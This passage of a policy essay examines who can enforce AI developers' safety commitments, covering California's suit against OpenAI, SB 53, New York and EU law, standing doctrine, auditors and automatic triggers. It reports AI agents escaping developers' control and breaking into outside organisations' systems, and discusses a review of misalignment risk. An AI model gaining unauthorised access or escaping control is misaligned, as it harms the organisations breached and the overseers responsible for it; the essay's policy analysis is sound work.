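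California Attorney General Bonta had trouble getting information from OpenAI even with a subpoena. In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accuses OpenAI of answering with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI did admit to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

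Bonta filed the complaint in San Francisco on November 16. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

That last accusation sounds like a violation of SB 53, which requires a company to follow its framework. The complaint's caption instead cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, and neither the caption nor the opening pages mention SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support the suit, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. SB 53 also leaves remedies under existing laws in place.

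The older laws have practical advantages for the state. SB 53 provides for a penalty but not for a court order that would make a developer change how it tests models. Bonta wants such an order, and he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he is challenging (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on what the company promised. The state argues that the company's tests endangered the public, so the company can't protect itself by editing its framework. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer that wrote a weak framework and followed it would have complied, however dangerous its tests were.

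OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July and to its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with the attorney general.

The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. The court has yet to decide that question, and Bonta's claims are still allegations.

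### Enforcers in New York and the European Union

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's framework law with laws in New York and Illinois that also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also leaves lawsuits to the state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers. An office that looks for problems itself is closer to a police patrol than a fire alarm, and it could find breaches that nobody has reported.

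The European Union's AI Act has the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforce the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can do this without first getting a court's approval, though a company can challenge its decisions in court. Some outsiders can file complaints, but the Commission can act without one.

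OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four risks that developers must consider under the EU's code of practice for these models. The code is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI may therefore have written the framework as much for European officials as for Californian ones.

| Law | Who can bring a case | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
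| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU's AI Act, for general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Three percent of a company's annual revenue is about eleven days' revenue. For a company that takes in $20 billion a year, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's limit for one violation. The comparison is imperfect because a California court could find many violations and the Commission may never impose its maximum. But a fine that rises with revenue can still deter a large company.

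### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public at the end of September 2026, can act on a broken promise without a framework law. The FTC Act of 1914 lets it challenge unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and if it matters to their decisions.

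If a company told customers in its safety framework that it tested every model for a certain danger, and it had skipped the test, the FTC could argue that it had deceived them. This would apply whether the framework was voluntary or required by law. The FTC would have more difficulty with a promise about models that only the company's staff use, since customers may never have relied on it. It would also be hard to accuse a company of deception if it had openly changed its policy before acting.

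The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under the act. Instead, it obtains an order that forbids the practice, often for 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company violates the order. The order can also turn a vague promise into a specific duty that the company can't rewrite on its own.

The FTC confirmed only that it was looking at risks to consumers, so it may not be examining the companies' frameworks. The commissioners decide by majority vote whether to bring a case, and if they decline, private citizens can't sue under the act.

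### When one official holds the right to object

Giving one official the sole right to object solves the volunteer's dilemma. California's attorney general has no reason to wait for someone else to enforce SB 53, because nobody else can. The office also has lawyers and the power to demand evidence, and an AI company can't fire the attorney general. One enforcer is likely to interpret the law more consistently than dozens of private litigants, and companies don't have to fear lawsuits from competitors that want to delay a product.

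But even a sole objector needs to gain more than they lose by objecting, and an elected attorney general gains little directly from safer AI. A case uses staff who could be working on fraud or pollution, and it may fail in public. Even a win may hurt the attorney general if the companies are popular or bring the state a lot of tax revenue.

Suppose that developers violate SB 53 20 times in a year and the attorney general has the staff to pursue two of the violations. Even if both cases succeed and bring the maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected penalty for a violation is $100,000. Twenty different objectors might have pursued more of them. Because only the attorney general can sue, no one else can take up a case that the office declines, and no one can compel it to explain why. A decision not to sue could mean that the evidence was weak, the lawyers were busy or the case was politically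 awkward.

Officials are more likely to pursue cases like the Hugging Face hack, which had an identified victim and made news around the world. A missing risk tier injures nobody in particular, so an office with limited staff will probably give it lower priority. But rules about testing and disclosure are meant to work before anyone is hurt, and an enforcer who waits for a victim uses them mainly as evidence afterwards.

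Bonta's office also agreed in October 2025 not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, on conditions that included leaving OpenAI's nonprofit in control. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the company, argues that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The agreement gives the attorney general influence over OpenAI beyond what SB 53 provides. It could also make the office reluctant to conclude that the company can't be trusted, since that would cast doubt on its decision to accept the deal.

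Similar laws in several places reduce the dependence on one person. If officials in California, New York and Brussels each had a 20% chance of acting on a breach, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would act would be 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%. Their decisions will not be fully independent, because they read the same news and can wait for each other. But they answer to different voters and governments, so a company's political influence in one place may not extend to the others.

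Officials can also use laws that aren't specific to AI. After the Hugging Face hack, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and demanded that it preserve its records of the incident, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. Most of their states had no framework law. The attorneys general relied on statutes such as consumer protection and data privacy laws, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* explains. Pennsylvania's attorney general can't collect California's penalty for a broken framework, but can sue if the same conduct deceived Pennsylvanians.

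## Standing: who should be allowed to object

When the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, no court or agency had to respond. An attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, but private people and organisations usually have to show that a dispute affects them before a judge will consider it. Courts call this requirement standing, and a judge can dismiss a suit for lack of it without deciding whether the defendant broke the law.

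Someone can have standing without having information, and can have both without the power to stop a release. A nonprofit with standing may know only what it has read in the news, while a researcher who has seen a company's internal tests may have no right to a ruling. Even a plaintiff who wins may get the ruling a year after the company released the model.

METR had information but neither of the other two when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and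 doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR based this judgement partly on examples the public could not see. Anthropic was free to ignore the review, even though it was probably the best-informed objection an outsider had made to an AI company's safety claims.

### Why a risk of catastrophe is hard to sue over

To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff must have a concrete injury, trace it to the defendant's conduct, and show that a court order would probably help. In 2021 the Supreme Court applied this test strictly in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent the alerts to businesses for 1,853 of them. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but TransUnion had not passed it on.

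The Supreme Court ruled five to four that only people concretely harmed by a violation could seek damages, as SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* records. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) explains why the 6,332 people whose alerts TransUnion had not sent out did not qualify. The closest traditional wrong was defamation, which requires someone to publish the false statement. The risk that TransUnion might send out the alerts later was not enough either, because a court looking back can tell whether that harm happened.

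Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the majority opinion, gave the example of a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. According to JD Supra, the danger was real, but she suffered no harm because the driver never reached her. An AI company that skips a safety test is in much the same position as the reckless driver if no one is harmed.

Plaintiffs have a better chance of standing if they ask the court to prevent harm rather than award damages. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a future risk can then be enough if it is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". But experts disagree enormously about how likely an AI catastrophe is and when it might happen. Courts also want an injury that is particular to the plaintiff, and a catastrophe threatens nearly everyone.

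Suppose that skipping a test adds a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would kill a million Americans. The expected death toll is 100, but each of about 340 million Americans faces an added risk of only about one in 3.4 million, so no individual has much of an injury to show a judge. Standing would be easy to prove after the disaster, but by then a court order would be too late to prevent it.

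Congress could not easily solve this by passing a framework law that let any citizen sue. The credit reporting law in the TransUnion case gave consumers a right to sue, but the Court still ruled that most of the class lacked standing. The standing requirement keeps unelected judges from settling policy disputes between people who merely disagree, but it suits harms that have already happened to someone. In September 2026, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers were sceptical that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

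### The nonprofits' suit in California

State courts can set their own standing rules. On November 12, 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The other plaintiffs were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the Hugging Face hack. It then alleges that other AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

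Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- trying to build AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

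The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. They want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones on the day of the filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want a separate order to stop AI systems from running research into more capable models by themselves. These demands go much further than asking companies to keep their promises, and none of the five practices is a breach of a safety framework.

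The nonprofits first have to show that they can sue. Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public, even over a business practice that had not affected them. Critics said lawyers were using the law to bring frivolous suits against small businesses without having a client. Voters responded by passing Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury and "lost money or property as a result of" the practice. The loss can be tiny, but it has to be economic, so fear of a catastrophe does not count.

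An organisation can meet this test by spending its own resources to fight a practice. Writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court, Evans (2023) set out this rule in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*. The association, which represents doctors, objected to the insurer's policy of discouraging referrals outside its network. The association estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours advising doctors, writing a guide and asking regulators to act. Aetna replied that the policy applied to individual doctors, not to the association. The court held that diverted staff time can count as lost money, even though the association would have paid the same salaries anyway.

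The court required that the practice threaten a genuine mission the organisation already had, and that the organisation have spent the resources on something other than the lawsuit or preparing for it. Otherwise any group could gain standing by hiring a lawyer. *Justice Evans's first opinion for the court broadens UCL standing* (2023), a post on the blog At the Lectern, points out that an organisation can now sue a company without being its competitor or customer.

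The AI plaintiffs rely on this kind of loss. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports their claim that they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with harms the companies' models could cause. The companies could reply that a group founded to campaign about AI is not diverting resources when it does so. That argument might work against the Alliance for Secure AI, but less well against Public Citizen, which also works on drug prices, health care and elections. Each group will probably need records of the work its staff stopped doing.

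Even with standing, the nonprofits would still have to prove that the companies' practices are unlawful or unfair, and persuade a judge to make an entire industry halt its most advanced work. As private plaintiffs, they can't win damages or civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. By November 13, Meta had declined to comment, no company had filed a response and no court had ruled.

Florida's attorney general made a narrower request in September, when he asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, but Bot Mutiny relays a statement by OpenAI that it paused training of its most capable models after the filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, so the motion may not have caused the pause, but the timing suggests that a serious objection can matter before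 anyone rules on it.

The Aetna decision might also help someone who wants to enforce a safety framework. Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, but the Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs sue separately over violations of other laws. A nonprofit that had spent money responding to a company's breach of its own framework could therefore ask a court to order the company to follow it. The company would argue that legislators meant only the attorney general to enforce SB 53, and the court would have to decide.

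### Comparing the possible objectors

A legislature could give any of several more groups standing to challenge a broken safety commitment, but each group would have some weakness as a challenger.

| Possible objector | Knowledge of breaches | Reason to object | Independence from the company | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | High, at least in their own team | Conscience, though their jobs and shares are at stake | Low | Some complaints from grudges |
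| Customers | How the product behaves | Strong if the breach hurts them | Fairly high | Suits over trivial losses |
| Competitors | The technology, but not a rival's tests | Commercial gain | High | High |
| Shareholders | Mostly what the company discloses | The value of their shares | Mixed | Suits brought mainly for legal fees |
| Nonprofits | Mostly public documents | Their mission, and publicity | High | Suits to win a policy fight |
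| Outside evaluators | Whatever the company lets them see | Professional reputation | Depends on continued access | Low |
| Licensed auditors | Potentially high, if the law guarantees access | Professional duty | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Low |

SB 53 bars developers from punishing some employees ("covered employees") for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

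California's AI law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety team probably qualifies, but an engineer who trains models and notices that a bad test result has disappeared may not, and a contractor does not. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap because it protects any employee who reports a violation of state or federal law, but it is less useful to someone who reports a danger that may be legal.

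SB 53 also doesn't let employees enforce the framework. If a company fires a covered employee for reporting a skipped test, the employee can sue over the firing but not over the skipped test.

Customers can show an economic loss most easily, because they have paid for something. But giving them more power to object will sometimes mean less caution. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", which the users consider an illegal agreement not to compete. Antitrust law exists for good reasons, and companies could easily use safety as an excuse to stop competing, but these customers are using their standing against a safety commitment.

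Competitors have the expertise and the money to bring a strong case. They can already use federal law to challenge false advertising that costs them business, which could include false claims about safety. But a competitor gains from delaying a rival's product even if the rival did nothing wrong. When Elon Musk, who had founded a rival AI company, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its original mission, it was hard to separate his principles from his business interests. A judge can require evidence before allowing such a case to delay a release, but the potential cost of a lawsuit may be enough to delay it anyway.

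Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a recent suit accusing Apple's leaders of knowingly using copyrighted material to develop its AI. A shareholder of an AI company could make a similar claim about safety. Framework laws make such a claim easier, because directors may not knowingly let a company break the law to increase its profits, and breaking a framework is now illegal in California.

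Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's main business are both public benefit corporations, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, but they generally need at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed on a stock exchange. An employee with a few shares would not qualify, and a large investor who does may prefer an early model release to a careful one.

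### Evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators come closest to combining knowledge with independence, but a company can stop inviting them. METR might reasonably worry that if it criticised Anthropic too harshly, it would get less access next time. Its October review was blunt anyway, but a less established evaluator might soften its criticism.

Two new California laws could reduce the dependence on invitations. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. If the state enforces those standards, a registered auditor that approved everything could presumably face consequences beyond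 a damaged reputation.

These laws cover who may assess a model and how assessors should behave, but they don't let assessors stop a release. In November 2026, a state report recommended going further by requiring companies to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Illinois's legislature has already gone further in one respect by passing SB 315, which Faegre Drinker describes as the country's first requirement that leading AI developers have a third party audit their safety practices. The audit includes checking whether companies follow their own commitments.

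Auditors still need a reason to report bad news about the companies that pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Auditors often reported that a factory's emissions were just within the legal limit when they were actually over it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

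The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether an AI model might deceive its developer, and a second auditor may disagree with the first in good faith. But the result is a strong reason for a state to assign auditors instead of just registering them. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing laws like SB 53, also argues that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI.

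### Paying people to object

Governments can also give people a financial reason to object. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects if their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has defrauded the government can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered.

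There is fairly good evidence that rewarding whistleblowers works. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the corporate frauds they studied in health care but only 14% in other industries. Health care companies receive a lot of government money, so their employees can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but a later study supports the same conclusion. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined the effects of court decisions that made rewards more generous in some parts of the United States. Whistleblowers there filed more suits, and a larger share ended in settlements. If the larger rewards had mainly attracted weak claims, that share would probably have fallen.

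In 2014, British financial regulators advised Parliament against American-style rewards for whistleblowers because they saw no evidence that payments would bring in more or better information. They also worried that people might make false reports or wait for wrongdoing to grow before reporting it.

Copying these schemes would do little to strengthen SB 53. A single violation carries a penalty of at most $1 million, so even a 30% share would pay the whistleblower no more than $300,000. An employee with $5 million in unvested shares and a 10% chance of losing them by speaking up would face an expected loss of $500,000, more than the largest possible reward. For rewards to work, a state would need much higher penalties or a reward that didn't depend on the penalty.

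California has also given private parties standing to enforce public rules. Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. Anyone can sue to enforce it after giving 60 days' notice, unless a public prosecutor takes the case. Those who sue can keep a quarter of the penalties. *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States following Enactment of California's Proposition 65* (Knox et al., 2024) found that the levels of many listed chemicals in people's bodies fell after California listed them, often in the rest of the country too. Companies may have changed their products nationwide because of Proposition 65, or the levels might have fallen without it.

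The law's critics also have a strong case. A small number of law firms bring many of the suits, and most of the settlement money typically goes to legal fees. Businesses protect themselves by posting warnings almost everywhere, so people learn little from them. Similar suits could give AI companies one more reason to keep their promises vague.

The Private Attorneys General Act, or PAGA, in force since 2004, lets California workers sue employers for labour law penalties that the state would otherwise have to pursue. Its supporters argue that the state has far too few inspectors to enforce the law alone. Employers complained that lawyers were using minor errors, such as mistakes on payslips, to threaten enormous penalties. In 2024, business and labour groups agreed on a reform that raised workers' share of the penalties from 25% to 35% but reduced the penalties for employers that take reasonable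 steps to comply. The reform also generally requires workers to have personally suffered the violations they sue over.

That last change would be awkward in a framework law, because a skipped test may not injure anyone, but the other safeguards could carry over. A law could require private objectors to notify the attorney general and give the company a short time to correct the breach before suing, and could let them seek a court order but not money. This would leave little profit in weak cases but also little money to fund good ones, so probably only nonprofits and wealthy individuals would bring those.

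### A right to an answer

Britain has an easier way for outsiders to force a decision. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the government can designate consumer groups to make "super-complaints" about markets that seem to be significantly harming consumers. The competition regulator must publish a reasoned response within 90 days, saying what it will do, if anything. The group doesn't need to have been harmed itself or to prove that any particular company broke the law.

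In 2005 the charity Citizens Advice made a super-complaint about payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover loan repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost their job. Regulators investigated and, about six years later, banned lenders from selling the insurance alongside a loan. In 2009 the Campaign for Real Ale complained about contracts that forced many pubs to buy their beer from the company that owned the pub. The regulator answered within the deadline but decided to take no action. A right to an answer doesn't guarantee action, but it does guarantee attention and a public explanation, which the Midas Project has never had from a regulator.

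Designating which groups may object lets the government exclude those that would use complaints to harass a competitor. It also reduces the volunteer's dilemma, because a small number of designated groups can agree on who will object. But a government could designate only groups that rarely embarrass it.

Article 89 of the European Union's AI Act lets "downstream providers", businesses that build their own AI systems on another company's model, complain to the AI Office that the company has broken the law. They must explain the facts and say which rules they think it broke. These businesses know how the model behaves and often have a commercial reason to want it safe. But they depend on the company for access to the model, so they may be reluctant to complain.

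Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The panel doesn't have to show that anyone has been hurt or that a company has broken a rule, so an alert suits catastrophic risks much better than the federal test in the United States. The European Commission may investigate after an alert but doesn't have to. Neither article sets a deadline for a response, so both are weaker than a British super-complaint in that respect.

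Nobody appears to have publicly used either route so far, which isn't very surprising because the Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models only since August 2026. The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, according to a Euronews report summarised by Bot Mutiny, but it doesn't need a complaint to do that. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents.

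### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In September 2025, Public Citizen made a more informal objection by writing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings. It asked them to reject a plan to give OpenAI's nonprofit a $100 billion stake in its for-profit business. Both attorneys general had authority over the plan because they supervise charities in their states. Public Citizen had no such authority and no right to a reply.

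Both officials allowed the restructuring in October 2025, after OpenAI made concessions. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation and negotiations lasting a year and a half. Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose, made safety a priority and stayed in California.

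The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit business. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the interests of shareholders. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

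That committee has more power than any of the other objectors compared here. It can learn what employees know, it doesn't have to persuade a judge, and it can stop a model before release instead of seeking a remedy afterwards. Management can't take away that power by rewriting the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, because the committee can act without finding that the company has crossed one.

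The committee's independence is less certain. Many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the for-profit business, although the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not. Outsiders can't require the committee to consider a complaint or explain why it allowed a release. The attorneys general can enforce the conditions, but the conditions only allow the committee to halt a release and never require it to.

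## Automatic triggers: rules that act without an objector

The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release but is never required to. An automatic trigger removes that choice. In the formula for the chance that a breach has a consequence, a perfect trigger would make it certain that someone sees the breach, has standing and objects. Real triggers fall short of this, and some still need an objector.

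### The five parts of a trigger

A sensor in a lift measures the weight on board. If the weight exceeds a threshold, which might be 1,000 kilograms, the consequence is that the lift stays at its floor until somebody gets out. An engineer with a key may have an override, a power to stop or suspend that consequence.

A legal trigger has the same five parts, but people usually do the work of the sensor and the motor, so a rule that looks automatic on paper can still depend on someone objecting. If the lift's passengers had to add up their own weights and report the total, someone late for a meeting might round down, and another passenger would have to object. If the lift displayed a warning but moved anyway, someone would have to persuade a passenger to get out.

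### The 60-day clock on war

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to stop presidents from fighting long wars without its approval. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report this to Congress within 48 hours. Sixty days after the report is filed or due, the president must withdraw the forces unless Congress has declared war, authorised the operation or extended the deadline, or cannot meet because of an attack. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely. The fighting is therefore supposed to stop if Congress does nothing.

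In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over its conduct in Kosovo, and President Clinton notified Congress on March 26. On April 28 the House rejected a declaration of war by 427 votes to 2, and a resolution authorising the air campaign failed on a 213 to 213 tie. But the House refused to order a withdrawal, and Congress later funded the operation. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit expired on May 25, and the bombing continued until June 10.

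Thirty-one members of the House, led by Tom Campbell, a California Republican, sued. In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that they lacked standing. The court reasoned that Congress could have stopped the president in other ways, by passing a law against the operation, cutting off the money or beginning impeachment.

This almost reversed the deadline's effect. Under the Resolution, a president needs a majority in both chambers to continue a war past the deadline. After *Campbell*, members who want to stop a war need a new law, which the president can veto, so they may need two-thirds of both chambers. A tied vote should have ended the Kosovo campaign, but the campaign continued.

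Presidents also largely decide whether the 60-day limit applies. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it did not apply to the bombing of Libya because the American part was too limited to count as "hostilities". In the Resolution's first fifty years, only one president's report cited the provision that starts the clock. Gerald Ford submitted it in 1975, after the rescue of a merchant ship's crew was already over.

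The deadline may still encourage presidents to plan short operations, and it gives their critics a date to cite. But someone has to make the president comply, and the members of Congress who tried could not get a hearing on whether he had broken the law.

### Ballot initiatives that get a review without a lawsuit

Ballot initiatives offer the closest comparison between automatic review and review only after someone sues, because the same single-subject rule can be enforced either way. Marshfield counts 24 states that allow citizen initiatives, 18 of which limit each initiative to one subject. In a few states, courts must approve every proposal before it reaches the ballot.

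In Florida, the attorney general must ask the state's Supreme Court for an opinion on an initiative once its sponsors have gathered a set share of the signatures they need, even if nobody opposes the measure. In Colorado, a three-member Title Board must find that a proposal has one subject before its sponsors can collect signatures. That check is automatic, but the state's Supreme Court reviews the board's decision only if a voter who disagrees with it appeals.

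Both states check proposals before anyone has relied on them, which avoids the disruption that followed when Illinois struck down an anti-crime law after almost five years. But guaranteed review still depends on the reviewer's judgment. In 1998 Florida's court rejected an initiative to protect patients' choice of health care provider from limits imposed "by law or contract", because it decided that government rules and private contracts were two subjects. Marshfield argues that judges could split almost any initiative this way. Colorado's board was too lenient, in the court's view. It approved an animal rights initiative that the court struck down in 2021 after an objector appealed.

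Comparing how often courts reject proposals under the two systems can mislead, because a court that reviews every proposal may reject a smaller share yet miss fewer violations. Suppose that 20 of 100 proposals break the rule. If opponents challenge ten and the court correctly strikes down eight, its rejection rate is 80%, but 12 violations survive. If the court instead reviews all 100 and correctly strikes down 18, its rejection rate is only 18%, but it misses just two violations. These numbers are invented, but automatic review does lower the rejection rate, because it includes many proposals that nobody would have bothered to challenge.

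Automatic triggers probably help most with obscure proposals. Marshfield notes that campaigns on 159 statewide ballot questions raised more than $1.3 billion in 2024. An initiative on abortion or gambling is likely to have an opponent who can afford a lawyer, while a technical change to a state agency may have no such opponent.

### Budget cuts that Congress cancelled, and cuts that happened

The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 requires the White House budget office to keep a running tally of what new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit. If, at the end of a congressional session, the tally shows a net cost for the year, the president must order cuts to Medicare and other programmes. No president had ordered such cuts by early 2026.

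Congress has passed several laws that should have led to automatic cuts. It removed the cost of the 2017 tax cuts from the tally. It twice postponed the cuts due after the $1.9 trillion pandemic relief law of 2021. In November 2025, the law that ended a 43-day government shutdown also prevented the cuts that President Trump's tax and spending law would have caused.

This record complicates the Byrd rule's apparent lesson that a rule holds better if waiving it requires opponents' votes. That requirement protects an automatic trigger only if the opponents would rather let it take effect than override it. A party can pass a costly budget bill in the Senate with a simple majority, but it normally needs 60 votes to cancel the automatic cuts. The other party could refuse and let the cuts happen, but it never has, because it doesn't want to cut Medicare either. In 2021, the Medicare cut alone would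 have been about $36 billion in the first year.

A different trigger did lead to cuts in 2013. The Budget Control Act of 2011 gave a special congressional committee a few months to agree on at least $1.2 trillion in deficit reduction and set automatic cuts in case the committee failed. It reached no agreement. Congress delayed the cuts by two months and made them smaller, but on March 1, 2013, President Obama ordered cuts of about $85 billion. The Government Accountability Office later reported that seven agencies had put more than 770,000 employees on unpaid leave for between one and seven days. When leave for air traffic controllers delayed flights, Congress acted in less than a week to let the aviation agency move money and bring them back.

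Congress had the same formal power to cancel the cuts in both cases. In 2013, though, Republicans opposed replacing them with further tax rises, and Democrats opposed replacing them with spending cuts alone. Cancelling the pay-as-you-go cuts requires no replacement, so it is much easier to agree on.

The 2013 trigger imposed its cuts automatically but failed at its main purpose. The cuts were meant to be so unpleasant that the committee would reach a deal to avoid them.

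### Weak banks and falling markets

In the 1980s US regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover. The cleanup cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 1991 Congress responded with a system called prompt corrective action, which ties regulators' duties to a bank's capital, the cushion that absorbs its losses. A bank that falls below the first threshold must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to close it or justify doing something else.

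The financial crisis tested this system. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that more than 300 insured banks had failed since 2007, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. Use of prompt corrective action had grown tenfold, but every bank that went through the process because of falling capital and then failed had caused the fund a loss. Relative to the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from banks that failed without going through it.

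Part of the problem is that capital falls late, because a bank may make reckless loans for years before borrowers stop paying and it has to record the losses. Regulators also rely heavily on the bank's own accounts. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it collapsed in March 2023, although the bonds it held had lost much of their value.

The banking trigger has some value. Regulators told the auditors that it helped them close banks in an orderly way and encouraged other banks to raise capital. The comparison of losses can't show how much more the failed banks would have lost if regulators had waited, as they did in the 1980s. But the trigger can't prevent much when a bank crosses the threshold only after the damage is done.

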